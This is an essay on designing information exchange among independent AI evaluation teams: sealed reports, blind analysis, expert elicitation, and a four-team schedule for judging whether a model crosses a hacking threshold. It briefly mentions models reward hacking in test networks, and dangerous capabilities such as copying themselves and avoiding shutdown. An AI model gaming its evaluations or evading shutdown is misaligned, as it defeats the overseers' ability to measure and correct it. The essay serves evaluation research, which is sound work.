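Limiting each side to one extra experiment is sensible, because otherwise a side that dislikes the results can always ask for another test. The developer would be a poor arbiter of an AI evaluation, because it has a stake in the result and may control access to the model.

In an erratum later that year, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman acknowledged that the method wasn't new. In 1988, Latham, Erez and Locke had used it to find out why Latham's and Erez's research teams kept getting different results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. According to SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, Latham and Erez systematically reviewed each other's studies and designed four experiments together, with Locke as mediator. Much of the difference in results arose because,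 when assigning goals to people who had no part in setting them, Latham's team gave reasons while Erez's gave curt instructions. A difference like that is easy to leave out of a list of settings, and a team may notice it only when a rival asks exactly what it did.

Participants in adversarial collaborations generally like the method, but few concede defeat. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who took part in 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Yet 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

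These figures are self-reported, and they probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had completed a project or nearly done so. The arbiters' views are more useful for evaluators. They thought that the two sides, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results, and that having an opponent led each side to more careful methods and more restrained conclusions. One arbiter kept herself from knowing which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

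### Experts who meet before a trial

English civil courts have a routine procedure for experts who disagree. Under Rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a court can order the two sides' experts to discuss the issues and, where possible, agree on an opinion. It can then require a joint statement that lists what they agree and disagree on and summarises their reasons for disagreeing. Each expert has usually written a report by then, so the statement doesn't replace their separate findings.

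The rules also limit how far clients can influence the experts they pay. Experts' duty to the court overrides any obligation to their clients, and official guidance forbids lawyers to tell experts not to agree. An agreement between experts doesn't bind the clients unless the clients consent. When a developer pays for an evaluation, the contract could include similar protections, such as barring the developer from telling evaluators which points to concede to another team.

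What the experts say in their discussion stays out of the trial unless both sides agree to disclose it. This makes it easier for an expert to admit a mistake, but it conflicts with the aim of recording what changed and why. Evaluation teams might keep the conversation private, which should protect people who think aloud, and still publish every changed figure with the reason for the change.

If the experts still disagree, the judge can hear them together. This is called concurrent expert evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". The judge works through a list of disputed issues and asks each expert about the same point in turn. The experts can also question each other. This makes it harder for them to talk past one another than when they give evidence hours or days apart.

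Evaluations of hot-tubbing have been favourable but weak. Hazel Genn's 2012 interim report on a pilot in Manchester covered only a few cases, and a 2016 review by the Civil Justice Council relied heavily on opinions from judges, lawyers and experts. These evaluations can show that people found the evidence clearer or the trial shorter, but not whether judges reached the right answer more often, because nobody had an independent way to check. A confident or quick-witted expert might also do better in a live exchange than a careful one, which is a reason to keep the written reports.

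### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested how far cross-examination could reduce disagreement about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. They recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI.

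The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. In this study, cruxes are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

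The forecasts hardly converged:

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited policy responses to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

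Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since by the end both sides could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a shorter account of the study, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group's summary also left out the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon.

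The exchange did clarify the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave fairly similar odds that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. They differed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

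One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes capability evaluations will settle the wider debate about AI risk.

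Arithmetic partly explains why people expect their forecasts to change little. A rational person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1% or more, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Similarly, an evaluation team that is almost certain a model is harmless can't expect any one test to change its mind much. Asking what would change its mind is still worthwhile, because an unlikely result could change it a lot.

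Evaluation teams should usually find it easier to agree than these participants did, because a team can rerun a test, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. The study is a better guide to disputes about what a result implies outside the test, such as whether a model's skill in a practice network would help a real attacker. Two teams might understand each other perfectly and still disagree about this, and pressing them for a joint verdict would only hide the disagreement.

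The study also gives some reassurance that people can discuss a question for weeks without giving up their own judgement. But the participants had publicly taken contrasting positions and knew the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The study had no comparison group that worked without discussion, and nobody knows which side is right, so we can't tell whether the participants were independent or just stubborn.

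### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Cross-examination needs somebody who is prepared to disagree. When everyone agrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate, as some groups did in the hidden-profile experiment. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a member who seemed to sincerely hold a minority view. Sincere dissent did more to stimulate the groups' thinking and solutions, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate actually held the view she had been told to defend.

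One likely explanation is that people take an argument less seriously when they know someone has been told to make it. They may also feel that they have done their duty by appointing a critic. The experiment measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not whether groups reached the right answer, so it doesn't show that sincere critics would find more errors in an evaluation.

It does suggest that a team which got a different result should do the questioning itself, instead of leaving it to a neutral person with a list of objections. That team has its own runs to defend and knows from experience where the test can go wrong. If all the teams agree, an appointed critic is probably better than none, especially if the job is to search the transcripts for wrongly marked answers, because a parser error matters whether or not the critic who finds it doubts the result.

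## How should the exchange between teams be designed?

Cross-examination is most useful when each team arrives with its own finding to defend. The organisers therefore have to decide what teams withhold from each other and for how long, who takes part, and what they publish. The rules should vary with the type of information, rather than requiring teams to share everything or nothing, because receiving a bug fix affects a team very differently from hearing another team's verdict.

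| Stage | What the teams could share | Gain in understanding | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Definitions of the capability, of success and of the threshold | The findings answer the same question | Small, though a bad definition misleads everyone |
| Before testing | A few common tasks | The teams can spot a broken set-up | Small, if most of each team's tasks are its own |
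| During testing | Bug fixes and facts about the model | Fewer false failures | Small, unless everyone adopts one harness |
| During testing | Attacks and prompts that work | Other teams catch up quickly | Large in a search, because they may stop looking elsewhere |
| After each team locks its first finding | Code and transcripts | Other teams can find mistakes and reuse good methods | Moderate |
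| After the teams have read the transcripts | Reasons, then verdicts | The teams learn which disagreements the evidence doesn't explain | Moderate at this stage, large if it happens earlier |

Nobody has measured these harms for AI evaluation teams, so the estimates here are rough judgements based mostly on how other groups behave. The harms depend a lot on timing. A verdict that arrives on the first day can shape a team's whole search, while one that arrives after the team has locked its report can only affect the revision.

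Some technical facts are worth sharing immediately. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. A team that doesn't know this could badly underestimate the model, and sharing it doesn't restrict which attacks the team can try.

### Private estimates before and after discussion

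The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the average or the median. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two.

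A summary of figures gives people little to reason about, however, so the IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question and gives a private estimate. Experts may consult anyone except each other.
2. **Discuss.** An analyst shows everyone's estimates under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could explain them.
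3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst averages the second estimates and reports the individual ones alongside.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, not to produce consensus. Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back past data until experts have made their first estimate, because they may anchor on it. For an evaluation team, the equivalent would be the developer's own test results.

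Under the protocol, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. The analyst then widens or narrows the ranges so that they all have the same level of confidence. Suppose an evaluator's best guess for a model's success rate is 15%, with a range of 10% to 25%, and she is 60% sure of the range. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 15 − 5 × 80/60 ≈ 8%, and the upper end becomes 15 + 10 × 80/60 ≈ 28%. Teams can then see whether their estimates conflict or one team just stated a narrower range.

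Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions whose answers became known later. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, which estimated 14 quantities on or around the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. Six groups improved and two got slightly worse.

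Discussion improved the estimates modestly. On the study's error scale, where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round. Averaging the separate estimates within each group lowered the median to about 0.032, and discussion then lowered it to 0.027, so averaging helped about twice as much as discussion. Discussion also improved the calibration of the groups' 80% ranges, which contained the true value 69% of the time before it and 77% afterwards. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

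The method of combining estimates can greatly affect the result. On one question, every expert in a group but one put the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average came to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Using the median of the first estimates would have avoided most of the initial error without any discussion.

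Discussion could be more valuable for evaluation teams than it was for the reef experts. The experts mostly had general knowledge to contribute, whereas evaluation teams have test results that others can inspect and rerun.

### Hiding the result from the people who analyse it

The IDEA protocol protects a team from being swayed by other teams' answers, but the team may still stop looking for bugs when it gets the result it expected. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommend blind analysis, in which a computer program or a colleague disguises the data, and the analysts make their decisions and debug their software before they learn the real result.

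Suppose a model takes over 28 practice networks in 100 attempts, but 12 of the successes might be reward hacking. If the threshold is 20%, the model crosses it if the team accepts all 12 but scores only 16% if the team rejects them all. A team that knows this will find it hard to judge each run on its merits. A colleague could instead mix the 12 transcripts with doubtful runs from other models and remove the models' names and the totals. The team would then rule on every run before learning the score.

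Another technique is to add the same secret number to every score. The team can still see that one harness beats another by 8 points, but not whether either result exceeds the threshold.

Blinding is more flexible than preregistration, in which a team commits to its methods before collecting data. A preregistered plan can turn out to be unsuitable once the team sees what the data look like, while a blinded team can adapt its plan as long as the outcome stays hidden. But as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out, blinding requires at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to analyse it. Two evaluation teams could disguise data for each other.

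Blinding clearly stops analysts from steering towards a result they can't see. How much it would improve AI evaluations depends on how much steering happens now, which nobody knows. Blinding can't fix a faulty task, and a team may still find an obvious bug after the results are revealed. The team should then fix the bug and publish the figures from before and after the fix.

### Showing the evidence in a deliberate order

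Outside information can also bias forensic examiners. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry criticised the examiners' circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print influenced how they read the print from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the crime scene print to the suspect's, partly in response to that finding.

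Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call this approach linear sequential unmasking. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features and how confident she is in them. After seeing the suspect's print, she may revise her first analysis within limits, but she has to document each change.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the idea to expert decisions in general. Experts should start with the actual data, then receive other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that helps laboratories apply this to real cases.

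For an evaluation team that reviews another team's work, a sensible order would be:

1. raw transcripts, without marks or totals
2. the marking rules and the marks
3. the other team's reasons
4. its verdict

The reviewers would write down what they think after each step. If they change their minds only at the fourth step, when they learn the verdict but no new evidence, readers have good reason to suspect that the reviewers deferred to it.

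Dror and Kukucka cite research showing that people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. That supports controlling the order, but it is weaker evidence that this particular order prevents mistakes in real casework. The order also can't hide everything, since reviewers who read a transcript in which the model takes over a network can infer a good deal about what the other team probably concluded.

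### Two teams at CERN

Two much larger teams at CERN, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, searched for the Higgs boson separately. Each built its own detector at the same accelerator, partly so that they could verify each other's conclusions, according to Symmetry. The detectors were very different, and the teams wrote separate software to identify particles.

In mid-June 2012, CMS unblinded its analysis and found strong signs of a new particle. ATLAS had signs of its own, but neither team knew exactly what the other had found. Gianotti and Incandela (2022), the two teams' spokespersons at the time, recall in *Higgs10* that they updated each other almost daily, and that only they and CERN's Director-General had the full picture. They withheld each team's results from the other to maintain confidentiality, to keep the teams from influencing each other and to keep emotions out of the work. Both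 teams presented their results on 4 July.

Although the teams worked separately, each knew roughly where the other had seen something, because both had reported hints at a mass of around 125 GeV the previous December. They also depended on the same accelerator. The spokespersons knew both results and could have influenced their own teams without meaning to, for example by asking for extra checks.

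The same teams pooled their work for other purposes. They had already combined earlier searches because more data gave them a better chance of finding the particle or ruling it out. ATLAS reported that talks began more than a year before the combined result, and that the teams first had to agree on a joint method. In 2015 they published combined measurements of many of the new particle's properties, which were more precise than either team's alone, according to NWO-I's *ATLAS and CMS experiments shed light on Higgs properties* (2015).

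In the Higgs search, thousands of people, many at the same laboratory, managed to keep their results separate for several weeks, though this doesn't show that the secrecy prevented any errors. AI evaluators could still borrow the idea of letting a very small group see every team's results. The group could notice that one team's set-up had failed, or that two teams were about to publish contradictory findings, without telling any team what the others had found.

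### A schedule for four teams

Suppose a regulator asks teams A, B, C and D whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold. The developer gives them 20 working days of access, and a coordinator who works for neither the developer nor any of the teams runs the exchange.

| Working days | What the teams do | What they can see of each other's work |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Agree on definitions, register their plans and prepare their own practice networks | Definitions and ten common tasks |
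| 1–2 | Run the common tasks. The coordinator compares the scores and tells a team only if its set-up seems broken | Nothing more |
| 3–10 | Search separately for the best way to elicit the capability | Bug notices from the coordinator |
| 11 | Submit sealed reports with a success rate, a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and the reasons | Nothing more |
| 12–13 | Read one another's code and transcripts, and write down what they think each set shows | Evidence, but not totals, reasons or verdicts |
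| 14–17 | Open the sealed reports, question each other and rerun disputed or promising attacks | Everything |
| 18 | Write revised reports privately | Everything except the revised reports |
| 19–20 | Remove hazardous details and publish | Everything |

The definitions have to be specific enough that the teams can't renegotiate them later. Here the teams agree that the model crosses the threshold if it can take over at least 20% of practice networks of a certain type, without human help and for no more than $500 per attempt.

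Each team can seal its report by sending the others a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code, and it won't match if the team has changed even one character. The teams therefore don't have to trust the coordinator to protect the originals. Requiring each report to state a success rate and a probability stops a team from sealing something so vague that it fits any outcome.

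Suppose that each team makes 50 attempts on its own networks:

| Team | Sealed success rate | Sealed probability of a crossing | Success rate after the exchange | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 24% | 85% |
| B | 12% | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| C | 36% | 95% | 26% | 90% |
| D | 8% | 5% | 26% | 85% |

Three of the four teams conclude in their sealed reports that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. But team C found a better attack. When the other teams read C's transcripts, they notice that 5 of its 18 successes relied on a password file that C had accidentally left on the network. Without those, C's success rate falls to 26%. The other three teams then try C's attack on their own networks, and it succeeds 12, 11 and 13 times out of 50 attempts each.

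The reruns are better evidence than C's corrected score because the teams chose C's attack for its success on C's networks, and some of that success may have been luck. The 150 reruns used other networks, and 36 (24%) succeeded. The standard error is the square root of 0.24 × 0.76/150, or 3.5 percentage points. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 20% is about 87%.

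Team B still says 60%, because it thinks some of the practice networks were easier than the definition allows. Nobody should press B to agree with the others. The teams publish both versions of every report, a list of changes with the reason for each, and B's dissent. Readers can see that the agreement came after the exchange and was based on reruns, and they can judge B's objection.

Publishing the sealed reports may make a team worry about looking incompetent if its first answer was wrong. It would help if the regulator treated a well-explained change of answer as normal.

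### Keeping one team outside

In a variant of this schedule, team D submits its sealed report but takes no part in the exchange. Once A, B and C have written their revised reports, the coordinator gives D a description of C's attack, without any results or verdicts, and D tries it on its own networks.

If the attack also works for D, the group's finding doesn't depend on anything A, B and C persuaded each other to believe. If D's success rate is 4%, the group may have shared a mistake, such as a faulty rule for what counts as a takeover. D can check the finding this way only if it uses its own harness and applies the definition itself. Errors that all four teams share, such as a bad definition or a poor version of the model, would still go unnoticed.

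With 50 attempts, D provides only a rough check. If the true rate is 24%, the standard error is 6 points, so D could easily get a result between 12% and 36%. D also can't help the others find errors or have its own mistakes corrected. The arrangement still seems worthwhile with four teams. With two, a full exchange after sealed reports is probably better, since otherwise neither team would have anyone to question its findings.

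The coordinator should choose the outside team by lot. If the group could choose, it might leave out the team most likely to object.

### Matching the exchange to the task

The four teams in the example had to search for an attack, measure how often it worked and give a verdict. Many evaluations involve only one of these, which changes what the teams should share:

| Task | Share from the start | Hold back at first | How to combine the findings |
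|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest capability | Bug fixes and facts about the model | Attacks, prompts and reports of failure | Take the best result that survives checking |
| Estimate a score under stated conditions | Conditions, scoring guide and, for comparisons between models, the harness | Scores | Fix bugs, pool comparable results and report the remaining spread |
| Decide whether the model has crossed a threshold | Definition and the form of the answer | Reasons and verdicts | Publish each team's probability and any dissent |

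When teams are searching for a successful attack, they should work separately for as long as they might find different methods, since variety raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Once a team has a success that others can reproduce, separation has provided most of its benefit, and the teams can measure how reliable and how cheap the attack is. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. An attack that works 2% of the time at $50 per attempt costs about $2,500 per success, which might be well within a criminal's budget even though a 2% success rate may seem reassuring.

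When teams exchange scores, they need to distinguish how the model produced its answers from how they marked them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* says that marking should always be comparable, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Teams that mark answers in the same way will also make the same marking errors, so each team should have people mark a random sample of answers before they see the automated marks.

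Teams are most easily swayed by one another when judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because they may have no way to prove who is right. They should share all their evidence but record their probability estimates privately, both before and after discussion.

### Practical limits

The four-team schedule requires more time than many evaluators get. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with OpenAI's Astra. According to Hemming and colleagues' guide, even a round of expert estimates usually takes two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation. But teams can agree on definitions before access begins and read transcripts after it ends. They need the model again only for reruns, so a developer could help a great deal by offering a few more days of access later. If the teams have time for only one safeguard, each should write down its own finding before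 looking at the others'. Writing it down might take an hour.

Confidential tasks are harder to share safely. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, note that outside evaluators often reach a model through an interface on the developer's computers, which could in principle let the developer see every test. Evaluators can't easily verify a developer's promise not to record the tests. If four teams also exchange their tasks, the tasks could leak into training data from more places and ruin the test. Teams could share an attack method without the tasks, or let one reviewer from each team read the transcripts on a machine that doesn't allow copying.

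Some findings are too dangerous to circulate widely, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and developers. Trusted bodies and developers may receive details that the public shouldn't. In biology, only one vetted person per team might read the full transcripts. That person's colleagues would rely on a summary, so readers should know how many people checked the evidence.

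The developer is the most convenient go-between, because it already has contracts with every team and knows the model. But it would also see every finding first and could decide what to pass on. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. They acknowledge that developers might not want to give up that control, and that everyone would have to trust the intermediary.

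Keeping the developer at a distance can also make teams miss concerning behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment on an early audit by the group that later became METR. Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more of this behaviour if it had known more about their approach. A compromise is for the developer to answer technical questions in writing and send every answer to all the teams at once. The coordinator can also check that each team received the same version of the model, perhaps through an arbitrary identification number unrelated to how the model works.

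Some teams may have more prestige than others. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends showing estimates without names, so that seniority and reputation have less influence. Four evaluation teams would probably recognise each other's harnesses, so anonymity would offer only weak protection. Opening all the sealed reports at the same time should help more, because no team can wait to hear what the most prestigious one thinks. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy to any useful degree, which is a reason not to defer to status. However, a developer's engineers often know things about the model that nobody else does.

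### What current guidance says

The Network's best-practice guide gives detailed advice for a single team, and some of it supports the schedule above. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the team starts setting up the model. The guide also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions, report results from another, and record every setting they tried.

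The guide recommends that evaluators check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate any large discrepancy, to make sure they haven't received a faulty copy of the model. This check is sensible, but it conflicts with keeping teams apart because it shows a team an answer before it has its own. It also works poorly with the exploratory set of two to five questions that the guide suggests, since a model that normally gets 60% right will get two or fewer out of five right about 32% of the time. It would be better for a coordinator to make the comparison on a larger set of common tasks and tell the team only whether something looks wrong.

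The guide gives no procedure for an exchange between teams, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. The second omission is significant because teams are most likely to defer to one another when interpreting results. The Canadian guidance covers which audiences may see sensitive material, but not whether one evaluator should see another's findings before or after reaching its own. OpenAI's recommendations concern what evaluators should tell their readers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in San Diego and then, in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, listed what information evaluators should share as an unresolved question. The discussion there weighed openness against the risk of misuse and didn't mention the risk that teams might influence each other's conclusions.
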